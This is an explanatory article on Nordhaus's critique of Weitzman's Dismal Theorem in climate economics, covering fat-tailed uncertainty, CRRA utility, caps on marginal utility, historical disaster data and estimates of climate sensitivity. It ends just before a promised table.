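# Nordhaus's critique of Weitzman's Dismal Theorem

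## What Weitzman's theorem says

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, proved the Dismal Theorem in a paper on climate change. It concerns how much a society should give up today to have a little more to consume in a future that might be ruinously poor. Under Weitzman's assumptions, that amount grows without limit as the assumed cost of catastrophe grows. This is a problem for cost–benefit analysis, which weights gains and losses by their probabilities, because one remote possibility can make the total arbitrarily large. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who built the DICE economic model of climate change, replied that the assumptions are restrictive.

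The exchange ran from 2009 to 2011. Nordhaus had commented on Weitzman's manuscript, and he released his critique first, in the January 2009 discussion paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009). Weitzman published the theorem that February in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009), sixteen months after submitting the paper. He answered Nordhaus on 17 March in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009). Nordhaus returned to the same issues in a May 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010). The exchange ended with a journal symposium in the summer of 2011, with articles by Nordhaus, Robert Pindyck and Weitzman. Weitzman's article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011), restated his case with much less mathematics.

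### Utility and fat tails

Economists usually score a gamble by its expected utility. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add the results. Suppose the utility of consuming C is −1/C. A sure consumption of 1 scores −1. A coin flip between 0.5 and 1.5 has the same average consumption but scores −1.33. A sure consumption of 0.75 also scores −1.33, so a person with this utility would give up as much as a quarter of their average consumption to avoid the coin flip.

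The function −1/C belongs to the family U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), which has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with ln C as the case η = 1. Marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption, here equals C^(−η). Relative risk aversion, η, is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility rises when consumption falls by 1%. For −1/C, η is 2, a value Weitzman considers plausible. Halving consumption then quadruples marginal utility, and cutting consumption to a hundredth multiplies it by 10,000. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, a property Nordhaus disputes.

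A distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme values fall more slowly than exponentially, as they do under a power law. Weitzman illustrates this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a sustained doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He fits a fat-tailed Pareto distribution (a power law) and a thin-tailed normal distribution to the same two assumptions, an even chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The probability of at least 6°C is 6 percent under the Pareto distribution and 2 percent under the normal. For at least 10°C, the probabilities are 1.4 percent and 7 in ten million, so the Pareto figure is twenty thousand times as large. Evidence from the middle of the range does little to show which distribution is right. The fat tail in this example is in climate sensitivity, whereas the theorem needs one in the logarithm of consumption.

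### The two-period model

Weitzman reduces the problem to two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, C, is net of all damage from climate change, and the random variable in the model is its logarithm:

Y = ln C

Y is the logarithmic growth of consumption between the periods. At Y = 0 consumption is the same as today, and at Y = −4.6 it is a hundredth of today's level. The distribution of Y represents all the uncertainty about emissions, warming, damages and adaptation.

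The value today of an extra unit of consumption in the future depends on how badly people will need it. Weitzman measures this with the stochastic discount factor, which is future marginal utility divided by present marginal utility, times a factor β for impatience:

M = β·U′(C)/U′(1) = β·exp(−ηY)

Its expected value, E[M], is the amount of present consumption a person would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. If people in the future will almost certainly be rich, E[M] is small. A chance of ruin raises it, because a guaranteed unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing else.

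E[M] is also a familiar object in statistics. The moment-generating function of Y is the expected value of exp(tY), taken as a function of t, so E[M] is β times that function at t = −η. Whether E[M] is finite therefore depends on the lower tail of Y. When Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, there is a simple formula:

E[M] = β·exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

Suppose β = 1, η = 2 and μ = 1, so that consumption nearly triples in the median case. A unit of future consumption is then worth 0.22 units today if s = 0.5, exactly 1 if s = 1, and about 400 if s = 2. Each value is finite, but the value changes enormously with the spread s, which nobody knows in Weitzman's model.

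Weitzman calls this structural uncertainty, meaning that people are unsure about the probability model itself as well as which outcome it will produce. In the simplest version, they know the mean of Y and must infer s from n independent observations of past growth. (Weitzman also interprets the observations, very loosely, as the findings of n scientific or economic studies.) People begin with a prior density for s proportional to s^(−k), where k represents the strength of prior knowledge. He chooses this form because it does not depend on the units of measurement. Combining the prior with the data using Bayes' rule gives a density for s that falls like s^(−(n+k)) at large values.

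The predictive distribution for the next value of Y is an average of the normal curves for all possible spreads, each weighted by the probability of that spread given the data. This average of many narrow curves and a few very wide ones is a Student-t distribution. It looks almost like a normal curve in the middle, but far from the center its density falls only as the inverse (n+k)th power of the distance, while a normal density falls faster than exponentially.

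With this distribution, E[M] is infinite. It is now the average of the formula above over all values of s, and each value contributes a term containing exp(½η²s²). As s grows, this exponential grows faster than its weight shrinks, because the weight falls only as a power of s. A thousand observations make that power larger, but the exponential still outgrows the decline in weight when s is large enough. The result holds for every η above 0, so it doesn't require strong risk aversion. A smaller η only makes the exponential dominate at a larger s.

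Weitzman credits the first example of this kind to the economist John Geweke, whose *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed that expected utility under CRRA can cease to exist after a change in the distribution or in prior information. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) explain the connection in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*: for η other than 1, expected CRRA utility is a multiple of the moment-generating function of log consumption at 1−η, and for a Student-t distribution that function exists only at zero. Geweke's result concerns expected utility, whereas Weitzman's concerns expected marginal utility. The results differ at η = 1, where expected utility is the mean of Y and is normally finite, while E[M] is still infinite.

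Nordhaus also objects to Weitzman's terminology. The 2009 paper defines a fat tail as one that makes the moment-generating function infinite. Nordhaus argues that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition, and that Weitzman's makes the theorem a tautology by building in its condition. He has a point about the definition, but his objection doesn't apply to the step from the normal to the Student-t, which begins with a thin tail and reaches a fat one by ordinary Bayesian inference. Most of the theorem's content is in that step.

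### A floor under consumption

Nobody can use an infinite price in a calculation, so Weitzman sets a lower limit on consumption, which he labels D, for death. He admits that this limit is ad hoc but argues that it is better than the alternatives. Utility is (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η))/(1−η) when consumption is above D, and zero otherwise.

To give the floor some empirical footing he ties it to a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of dying. Suppose a person with consumption of 1 accepts a tiny probability q of death in return for λq of extra consumption. The expected loss is q times the utility of being alive at C = 1. The gain is λq, because marginal utility at that point is 1. Setting the two equal makes λ the utility of being alive, and solving for the floor gives:

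D(λ) = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

Weitzman assumes η above 1 at this step, so a higher λ always means a lower floor. With η = 2, the floor D is about 0.01 when λ is 100, roughly the value of one human life in years of average consumption, and about 0.001 when λ is 1,000. In the theorem, λ has to stand for something much vaguer, the rate of exchange between consumption and the risk of civilization's end. Weitzman presumes that this is far above 100 and hopes to estimate it to within an order of magnitude at best. An error of that size matters a good deal, because with η = 2 and β = 1 the floor caps M at about 10,000 when λ is 100 and at about a million when λ is 1,000.

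### The theorem and its proof

Write E[M | λ] for the expected discount factor when M stops rising at the floor D(λ). The Dismal Theorem is a statement about a limit:

For any given n and k, E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

For each finite λ the expectation is finite. What the theorem describes is its growth as one assumes an ever costlier catastrophe.

Weitzman allows the data to come from almost any thin-tailed distribution, not just a normal one. He allows even a uniform distribution, which rules out all values beyond fixed bounds once the spread is known. Because the spread is unknown and has no upper limit, those bounds could be arbitrarily far apart.

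Weitzman writes Y as μ + sZ, where Z is a standardized shock, and considers a single negative value of Z, −z, that has positive probability density. As λ goes to infinity, the floor drops to zero, and the contribution of that shock to E[M] contains the factor exp(ηzs)/s^(n+k). The numerator is marginal utility, which rises exponentially in s, and the denominator reflects the probability, which falls only polynomially. The ratio therefore goes to infinity, and so does E[M]. Weitzman calls this a loose sketch. For a rigorous proof, he relies on a 1999 result by Michael Schwarz that the predictive distribution of Y has power-law tails of order n+k whatever the original shape.

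The table shows whether marginal utility grows faster than the probability density of Y shrinks. It multiplies marginal utility by two different densities for Y, using η = 2 and n+k = 10 and leaving out constants.

| Y | Consumption (today = 1) | Marginal utility | Times power-law density | Times normal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 55 | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 22,000 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
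| −10 | 0.00005 | 490 million | 0.05 | 10^(−13) |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 2 × 10^17 | 23,000 | 10^(−70) |

Under the normal density, the product shrinks toward zero as consumption approaches zero. Under the power law, it shrinks until consumption is less than a hundredth of today's level, then keeps rising as consumption falls further. The infinity therefore comes from living standards at or below a few billionths of the present one, where Nordhaus's doubts about marginal utility start to matter.

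CRRA utility simplifies the proof but isn't necessary. Relative risk aversion only has to stay above some positive number as consumption falls. The assumption about the prior is harder to drop, because the limit is finite if the prior weight on large values of s falls faster than any power. Weitzman plays this down, arguing that k can be any number and that a finite answer would depend on the parameters of the prior that produced it. That is fair, but it also means that anyone with good reasons for ruling out very large spreads can avoid the theorem's conclusion.

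Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show that when the effects of good and bad years compound over a long horizon, very unlikely runs of years can determine the best choice even without structural uncertainty or fat tails. Expected utility in their model stays finite at any given horizon, unlike in Weitzman's, where it doesn't converge to a finite value.

### Why more data does not settle it

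For any fixed λ, more data helps. As n grows, the inferred spread approaches the true one, and E[M | λ] converges to its value when the true spread is known. But any finite amount of data that is enough for one λ is too little for some larger λ, so the convergence is pointwise but not uniform.

Suppose η = 2, n+k = 30, and the tail of Y is an exact power law. Raising λ from a thousand to a million doubles the distance to the floor, from Y = −6.9 to Y = −13.8. The probability of falling that far drops by a factor of about 500 million, while the cap on M rises by a factor of only a million, so the worst outcomes contribute less than before. Raising λ from a million to a trillion doubles the distance again and cuts the probability by the same factor, but the cap rises by a factor of a trillion, so the worst outcomes contribute almost 2,000 times more. Further observations would raise the λ at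 which this contribution starts to grow, but there would always be such a λ.

How much this matters in practice depends on how large λ could sensibly be. Weitzman accepts that ordinary analysis is sound when knowledge, n+k, is large relative to λ. He worries about climate change because he thinks data on extremes are scarce and no one knows how large λ is. By 2011 he was calling infinity "a side show". He wrote that economists should face the problem that any method of removing it leaves a large finite number that can depend heavily on the details of the method.

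In the abstract of his January 2009 paper, Nordhaus concludes that Weitzman "makes an important point about selection of distributions" in decisions under uncertainty. But he also concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet.

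## Whether avoiding ruin can be worth an unlimited price

One of those conditions is that the harm from losing all consumption has no limit. With CRRA utility and η above 1, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity. Any gamble that includes this outcome, however improbable, also has an expected utility of minus infinity. If a society can remove the risk and keep a little to live on, its expected utility becomes finite, so it should accept almost any price to do so.

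Nordhaus finds it unrealistic that people would pay an unlimited price to avoid ruin. His 2010 draft imagines that people could spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit Earth. Under CRRA utility, they would pay whether the probability of impact was 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or even 10^(−1,000,000). *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) repeats the example with most of the world's income as the price. Societies don't behave like this, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Health economists similarly put a finite value on preventing a death.

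The asteroid example tests only the utility function, because the asteroid either hits or misses and the distribution therefore has no tail. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and the result is infinite only if the probabilities fall slowly enough as consumption approaches zero.

### Putting a finite value on survival

Weitzman doesn't defend the absurd result. He agrees that no real society would pay everything it has, and for any finite λ his equations also give a finite price for removing a risk of ruin. With η = 2, utility above the floor is:

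U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C

Today's consumption of 1 has a utility of λ, and ruin has a utility of 0. Suppose that ruin has probability p and that society can remove the risk by giving up a share w of its consumption. The most it should pay is the share that leaves it no better or worse off than before:

(1 − p)λ = 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w)

The left side is the expected utility of living with the risk, and the right side is the utility of being safe but poorer. Solving for w gives:

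w = pλ/(1 + pλ)

When pλ is small, w is about pλ, the probability of ruin times the loss it would cause. As pλ grows, w approaches 1 but never reaches it, because each further sacrifice reduces welfare more than the last.

| Probability of ruin | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−10) | one billionth | one hundred-millionth | one ten-millionth |
| 0.005 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

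The first row settles the asteroid case, because at a probability of 10^(−10), λ would have to be ten billion before society should give up half its consumption. The dispute remains over the second row. For a risk of 1 in 200, the right payment could be a modest tax or most of the economy, depending on λ. Weitzman considers such probabilities relevant to climate change. In his 2009 paper, he puts the chance of eventual warming above 20°C at very roughly 1 percent.

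In *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman also imagine an asteroid, one with a 5 percent chance of hitting Earth in ten years' time. They expect that people would "pull out all the stops" to deflect it. This is compatible with Nordhaus's intuition, because their asteroid is 500 million times as likely to hit as the most probable one he considers.

### What spending on asteroids reveals

Nordhaus also appeals to what societies do. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, he points out in his 2011 article that physicists keep running collider experiments that, by their own account, carry a tiny chance of destroying Earth. He also compares two figures for asteroids: one as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting Earth each year, and the US government was then spending $4 million a year on tracking the threat.

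These examples count against an infinite λ as a description of behavior, but they are much weaker evidence about its actual size. Suppose that the $4 million removed the whole risk and that Americans consumed about $10 trillion a year. The formula then implies a λ of 40, less than half of the 100 that Weitzman takes as a rough value for a single human life. Taken literally, this would mean that the government values its citizens' lives less than they do themselves when they accept or refuse risky jobs. It seems more likely that officials neglect remote dangers, or doubt that more tracking would reduce the risk much. The collider is no better a guide to λ. Even with λ at 1,000, avoiding a 10^(−10) chance of ruin is worth only one ten-millionth of consumption, which the benefits of the research could outweigh.

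Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agrees that individuals are unlikely to pay large sums to avoid very improbable catastrophes, but he denies that this determines what society should pay. If social welfare combines everyone's utility, a small minority with an extreme dread of ruin can dominate the total. He shows that social welfare can even be unbounded when each person's utility is bounded, because the bounds can vary without limit from person to person. This result requires an idealized population; in a real one, the total is finite, though a few people may still account for most of it.

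### What a cap leaves open

The table supports Weitzman's main reply, which is that a cap only replaces infinity with a number that depends on the cap. He also points out that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility, with η = 2, in his climate model. He argues that if the function is wrong at the extremes, Nordhaus's results also rest on an arbitrary choice.

This last argument is only partly right. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that in Nordhaus's DICE model 10°C of warming reduces output by 19 percent, so consumption stays far from zero. A utility function can work well for losses of that size and still fail near starvation. But then DICE can't be used to determine how much to spend on avoiding the outcomes it leaves out.

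Other utility functions avoid the infinity without a sudden floor. Masako Ikefuji and colleagues proposed one in *Pareto Utility* (2013):

U(C) = 1 − (1 + C/σ)^(−k)

Here σ and k are positive constants. Marginal utility at zero consumption is finite (k/σ), and relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does, so Weitzman's theorem no longer applies.

The new function is better behaved, but its results still depend heavily on σ, which somebody has to choose. With k = 1 and a small σ, relative risk aversion is close to 2 at today's consumption, as in Weitzman's example. The share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability p of zero consumption is p(1 + σ)/(p + σ). For a risk of 0.005, this is 5, 34 and 83 percent when σ is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. These figures are almost exactly those in the table, because σ plays the same role as 1/λ.

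Millner is more optimistic. He rejects most objections to the theorem but accepts this one, and concludes that CRRA utility is unsuitable for fat-tailed risks. He finds that a broader family of utility functions, which includes the one above, makes policy fairly insensitive to the far tail for a plausible range of parameters. This is reassuring only to the extent that we know the value of consumption near zero.

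### When a thin tail justifies more spending

Pindyck also thinks marginal utility near zero should be very large but finite, perhaps some multiple of the value of a life. To work out the effect of such a limit, he compares two distributions for warming over this century, a thin-tailed exponential and a fat-tailed Pareto. Both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its level without warming, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it. With η = 2 and no cap on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto.

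He then stops marginal utility from rising beyond a chosen temperature. For any cutoff up to nearly 10°C, the exponential distribution now gives a higher expected marginal utility than the Pareto, and so justifies more spending on cutting emissions. This is because the exponential puts more probability on moderate warming, with a 36 percent chance of at least 2°C, against 23 percent under the Pareto. If marginal utility triples at the cutoff, as it might if a catastrophe also killed future generations, the exponential gives the higher expected marginal utility only for cutoffs up to about 6°C.

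So a fat tail doesn't always call for more spending. But the cap has to be low. With η = 2, Pindyck's cutoff in degrees is the same number as Weitzman's λ, because consumption at the cutoff is 1/(1 + T) and Weitzman's floor is 1/(1 + λ). A cutoff of 10°C therefore means a λ of 10, a tenth of the rough value for one human life. Pindyck's formulas give the following results at higher values, without the extra jump:

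| Consumption at the cutoff (today = 1) | Equivalent λ | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 5 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13.0 | 298 |

In this model, consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level only at 99°C of warming. The Pareto distribution gives that much warming a 0.2 percent chance, which is physically absurd, so the last two rows aren't forecasts. They matter only if ruin could come at much lower temperatures with a similar probability.

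Pindyck adds that the money for avoiding different catastrophes comes from the same budget. If there were 12 catastrophes, each worth 10 percent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one, society could not spend 120 percent of GDP to avoid them all. By the formula for w, if at most one of the 12 can happen, removing them all is worth 57 percent of consumption, or less than 5 percent each.

### The first unit and the total

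Weitzman's infinity differs from the one in the asteroid example. E[M] is the price of the first tiny unit of guaranteed future consumption, while the asteroid example concerns the total that society would pay to remove a risk. Weitzman treats an infinite E[M] as equivalent, for his purposes, to a willingness to pay all of output, but the two are not equivalent in general.

If η = 0.5, then U(C) = 2√C. Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and any chance of zero consumption makes E[M] infinite. But the utility of zero consumption is 0, so the most that society should pay to remove a probability p of it is a fraction 1 − (1 − p)² of consumption, or about 2p for small p. For an asteroid with a probability of 10^(−10), this is two ten-billionths of consumption.

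The same kind of result holds for every η between 0 and 1, because utility then has a lower bound even though marginal utility has no upper bound. Millner cites a 1974 result by Kenneth Arrow that if a utility function is increasing, concave and bounded below, expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. Weitzman's Student-t distribution fails the last condition because its upper tail is also fat, which makes expected consumption infinite. Applying Arrow's result therefore also requires some limit on how rich the future could be. Weitzman assumes η is above 1 when he introduces λ. This excludes these cases, but it is a stronger assumption than his theorem seemed to need.

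Even with η = 2, an infinite E[M] doesn't mean people should transfer everything to the future. Horowitz and Lange (*Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, 2014) show that where the stochastic discount factor applies at all, the best amount to spend is finite. They circulated the argument in 2008 as *What's Wrong with Infinity*, and Larry Karp made a similar one in 2009.

Suppose that future consumption is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, and that people today can move an amount x into the future with certainty. The first tiny amount is infinitely valuable. But the transfer guarantees future consumption of at least x, so each additional unit adds less value as x rises, while giving it up hurts people today more. The best transfer is the one at which the gain from another unit equals the loss, and Millner proves that under mild conditions there is exactly one. With η = 2 and no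 discounting for impatience, it is 22 percent of present consumption when p = 0.05 and 0.03 percent when p = 10^(−10). With the same utility function, people would therefore give up nearly everything to deflect the asteroid but only 0.03 percent of their consumption to stock an indestructible shelter. Karp found that in a lottery of this kind the best transfer depends about as much on impatience as on the probability of catastrophe.

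Millner doubts that climate policy offers anything like the shelter. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe without guaranteeing anyone a fixed amount of consumption. In his version, the probability density of warming T falls like T^(−g) at high temperatures, and consumption falls like T^(−γ). Expected utility is finite only if:

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2 and γ = 2, the value of γ in DICE, expected utility is finite only if η is below 1.5. With the steeper damages that Weitzman estimates, where γ is about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15. If cutting emissions can raise g above the threshold, society should spend at least enough to do so. If it cannot, expected utility is minus infinity under every policy.

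If expected utility is minus infinity even when society spends everything, it gives society no reason to spend everything. Nordhaus argues in the 2010 draft that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. This is correct if the losses are finite, because identical losses cancel out when policies are compared. Infinite losses don't cancel, so expected utility can't rank the policies until someone either caps the loss or finds a reason to assume a thinner tail.

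## Whether the tails are fat enough

Nordhaus argues for a thinner tail with a model simple enough to show where the dividing line falls. In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus leaves out Bayesian learning and assumes that the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, where c is consumption and a smaller k means a fatter tail. (This k is not the k in Weitzman's prior.) Marginal utility is c^(−η), so each level of consumption adds an amount proportional to c^(k−η) to expected marginal utility. The sum down to zero is finite only if that exponent is above −1, which means:

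η < k + 1

Utility is proportional to c^(1−η), one power of c higher than marginal utility, so expected utility is finite under the weaker condition η < k + 2.

Suppose k = 1.5 and η = 2. Leaving out constants, consumption between a tenth and a hundredth of today's level adds 0.43 to expected marginal utility. The next tenfold drop adds 0.14 and the one after that 0.04, so the total converges. With k = 1 and η = 3.5, the same three steps add about 650, 20,000 and 650,000, and the total is infinite. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, because the total does not converge as one includes rarer outcomes. He mistakenly gives k = 1.5 and η = 2.5 as an example in which expected utility and expected marginal utility are both finite. Only expected utility is finite there, because these values lie exactly on the boundary between convergence and divergence, where every tenfold drop adds the same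 amount to expected marginal utility.

This is consistent with Weitzman's result, because the two models have their power laws in different variables. If the density of consumption behaves like c^k near zero, the density of its logarithm, Y, behaves like exp((k+1)Y) as Y falls. A power law in consumption is therefore only an exponential tail in Y. Marginal utility is also exponential in Y, and may or may not grow fast enough to make its expected value infinite. Weitzman's Student-t distribution has a power law in Y itself. In terms of consumption, its density near zero behaves like 1/c divided by a power of |ln c|, which amounts to k = −1, so expected marginal utility is infinite for every η above 0.

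The two kinds of tail shrink at very different rates. With k = 3, each tenfold drop in consumption is 10,000 times less likely than the one before. In Weitzman's model with n+k = 10, a fall to a hundred-billionth of today's consumption is only 58 percent less likely than a fall to a ten-billionth. Nordhaus notes that the choice of which variable has the power law is another assumption behind the theorem. Theory alone doesn't settle that choice, so he turned to data.

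### Economic disasters since 1950

Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured declines over 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods and by more than half in 1.1 percent. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the worst declines. He then estimated the Pareto exponent of the declines and did the same for other samples, including one from Emi Nakamura and colleagues covering 24 relatively rich countries over the past century.

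| Sample | Estimated exponent | Limit on η if the exponent is k | Limit on η if the exponent is cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declines of at least 15% | 4.22 ± 0.16 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Declines of more than 70% | 2.36 ± 0.75 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 largest declines over 5 to 25 years | 2.31 ± 0.43 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 largest declines in the 24 countries | 3.87 ± 0.55 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Nordhaus takes k = 3 as a representative value and concludes that expected marginal utility could be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But his exponents seem to describe the cumulative probability rather than the density, whose exponent is k. His chart plots the logarithm of the chance that consumption falls below a given level, and he calls the slope the Pareto parameter. If that chance is proportional to c^a, the density is proportional to c^(a−1), so k = a − 1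 and the condition for a finite result is η < a. The frequencies above fit this reading. Declines of more than 50 percent are a tenth as common as declines of at least 15 percent, which implies a cumulative exponent of about 4.3.

If the exponent is 3, an η of only 3 is therefore enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. With η = 2, it is still finite at all four central estimates, so Nordhaus's conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin. For the worst disasters, the limit of 2.36 is only half a standard error above 2. Nordhaus acknowledges that the real uncertainty is larger, because overlapping periods count the same disaster several times. The observations at the extreme end of his chart all come from Liberia.

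It is also unclear what we can learn about the world from Liberia. Nordhaus argues that climate shocks raise the same issues as other disasters: how well a society adapts, whether it can get aid, and whether it turns to violence. He finds it difficult to see how climate change could do as much economic damage as the Second World War. Only one of the 25 largest natural disasters in the period he studied, in Iran, coincided with one of the largest economic declines, and he thinks the Iranian revolution probably caused that decline. This is decent evidence that economies withstand floods and earthquakes, but a ruined country can import food and send refugees abroad, which would be impossible if the whole world were in ruins.

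There is also a statistical problem. If national disasters were independent, nearly every country would have to collapse at once for world consumption to fall to a hundredth of its level, so the tail for the world would be far thinner than for any one country. If a single event could ruin every country, the tail would depend on the probability of that event, and no such event happened between 1950 and 2007. Nordhaus's chart also stops at a tenth of initial consumption. A Student-t distribution for Y can look much like his power law down to that point and differ from it completely at a thousandth.

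### What people know before they see the data

Nordhaus also objects to the prior that produces Weitzman's fat tail. He argues that most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics rather than from repeated samples, and that scientists also use expert opinion, theory and several kinds of statistics. He sees little reason to force all this into one formula.

A prior that excludes very large spreads avoids the infinity, so this is a good objection to the claim that fat tails are unavoidable. It is less useful for calculating a number, because a limit on the spread s must be tight to make much difference. With η = 2 and n+k = 10, the contribution of a spread s to E[M] is roughly proportional to exp(2s²)/s^10, which is 7 at s = 1, 3 at s = 2 and 1,100 at s = 3. An outcome one standard deviation below the median leaves people with 14 percent of median consumption if the spread is 2, and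 5 percent if it is 3. Someone would have to know enough about both the climate and the economy to accept a spread of 2 as possible and rule out a spread of 3.

Climate scientists don't generally use Weitzman's prior. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, surveyed research on fat tails in environmental economics and found that most studies of climate sensitivity start from a uniform prior. They knew of no study that had tested whether the resulting tail falls exponentially or as a power law. They also point out that a high 95th percentile doesn't show that a tail is fat, because a thin-tailed distribution with a large variance can have one too.

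There is a physical argument for a fat tail that doesn't depend on Weitzman's prior. Without feedbacks, doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. If feedbacks such as melting ice return a fraction g of any warming as further warming, the total is:

S = 1.2/(1 − g)

Equal increases in g produce ever larger increases in S, which is 3°C at g = 0.6, 6°C at 0.8 and 12°C at 0.9. A symmetric, thin-tailed distribution for g therefore gives S a long upper tail. This helps explain why, as Roe and Bauman recount, scientists became very confident about the lower bound on climate sensitivity while the upper bound remained hard to establish. But the formula breaks down as g approaches 1, so it describes the very end of the tail poorly.

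### Weitzman's estimates and the averaging problem

In the 2009 paper, Weitzman took his probabilities from 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had cited in 2007. Each study gave a level that climate sensitivity had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These levels averaged 7°C, with a median of 6.4°C. From these he inferred a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and, from a glance at the shapes of the tails, a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C.

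Weitzman then broadened the measure to include carbon that warming itself would release from permafrost, wetlands and the seabed. Margaret Torn and John Harte had estimated in 2006 that such releases add about 0.067 to g. In the formula above, this raises 3°C only to 3.6°C, but 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus says that Weitzman gave no empirical basis for roughly doubling the figures. This is unfair, since Weitzman cites three studies. Nordhaus also complains, with more justification, that Weitzman doesn't say how long these releases would take.

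Nordhaus's main objection is to averaging the studies' 95th percentiles, which gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. If several studies contain independent evidence about the same quantity, one should combine the evidence before finding the 95th percentile. One of the 22 studies had no finite 95th percentile, and would have made the average infinite if Weitzman had not substituted 8.2°C from another IPCC compilation.

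Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models with different methods, not as repeated observations from one model. The distinction matters a great deal. Take two invented studies that both have a best estimate of 3°C, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 1°C and 3°C:

| Method of combining the studies | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded | Level with a 1% chance of being exceeded |
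|---|---|---|
| Pool them as independent evidence | 4.6°C | 5.2°C |
| Average their percentiles | 6.3°C | 7.7°C |
| Treat them as rival models, each with a 50% chance of being right | 6.8°C | 9.2°C |

Nordhaus is right that averaging exaggerates the tail if the studies are independent evidence, but if they are rival models, averaging makes the tail too small. In his reply, Weitzman describes his method as averaging the 22 distributions, which would give the third row, but the calculation in his paper gives the second. The correct tail for the 22 studies must lie between the first and third rows, since many of them used overlapping data but made different assumptions.

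Heal and Millner (2015) observe that once economists merge rival models into a single distribution, standard decision theory treats it like a distribution from one well-tested model. Weitzman thought the dispute had little practical importance, because he would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing if Nordhaus's correction reduced it from 5 percent to 2 percent.

### Current estimates

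Later estimates of climate sensitivity are closer to Nordhaus's figures than to Weitzman's. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) combined evidence from physical processes, modern measurements and past climates to reach a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. That leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C, whereas Weitzman had put the 5 percent level at 7°C. With the same 0.067 of feedback added, the 5 percent level for his broad measure falls from 11.5°C to about 7°C. Nordhaus's preferred figures were slightly too low. He cited 18 climate models with a mean of 3.2°C and a standard deviation of 0.7°C, which would put the 5 percent level at about 4.4°C if the spread were normal.

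Research since then has mostly concerned the middle and lower end of the range. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, found that models with low sensitivity poorly reproduce the growing surplus of heat that satellites have measured. James Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, estimate a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate. If they are right, the whole distribution should shift upward, but that alone wouldn't make its tail fat.

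Weitzman's broad measure is harder to update. Emily Judd and colleagues (2024), in *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature*, found about 8°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide over geological time. That figure includes slow changes, such as the growth and retreat of ice sheets, which the IPCC's narrower measure leaves out. The finding makes large eventual warming harder to dismiss, though it isn't a forecast for the next two centuries.

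The new numbers also don't determine the shape of the tail. In his 2011 article, Weitzman extended his comparison of Pareto and normal distributions to different concentrations of greenhouse gases. The table gives his probabilities of at least 10°C of eventual warming, and new probabilities from the same two distributions fitted to the IPCC's 2021 figures (an even chance of at least 3°C and a 5 percent chance of at least 5°C). Concentrations are in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, and 560 ppm is double the preindustrial level.

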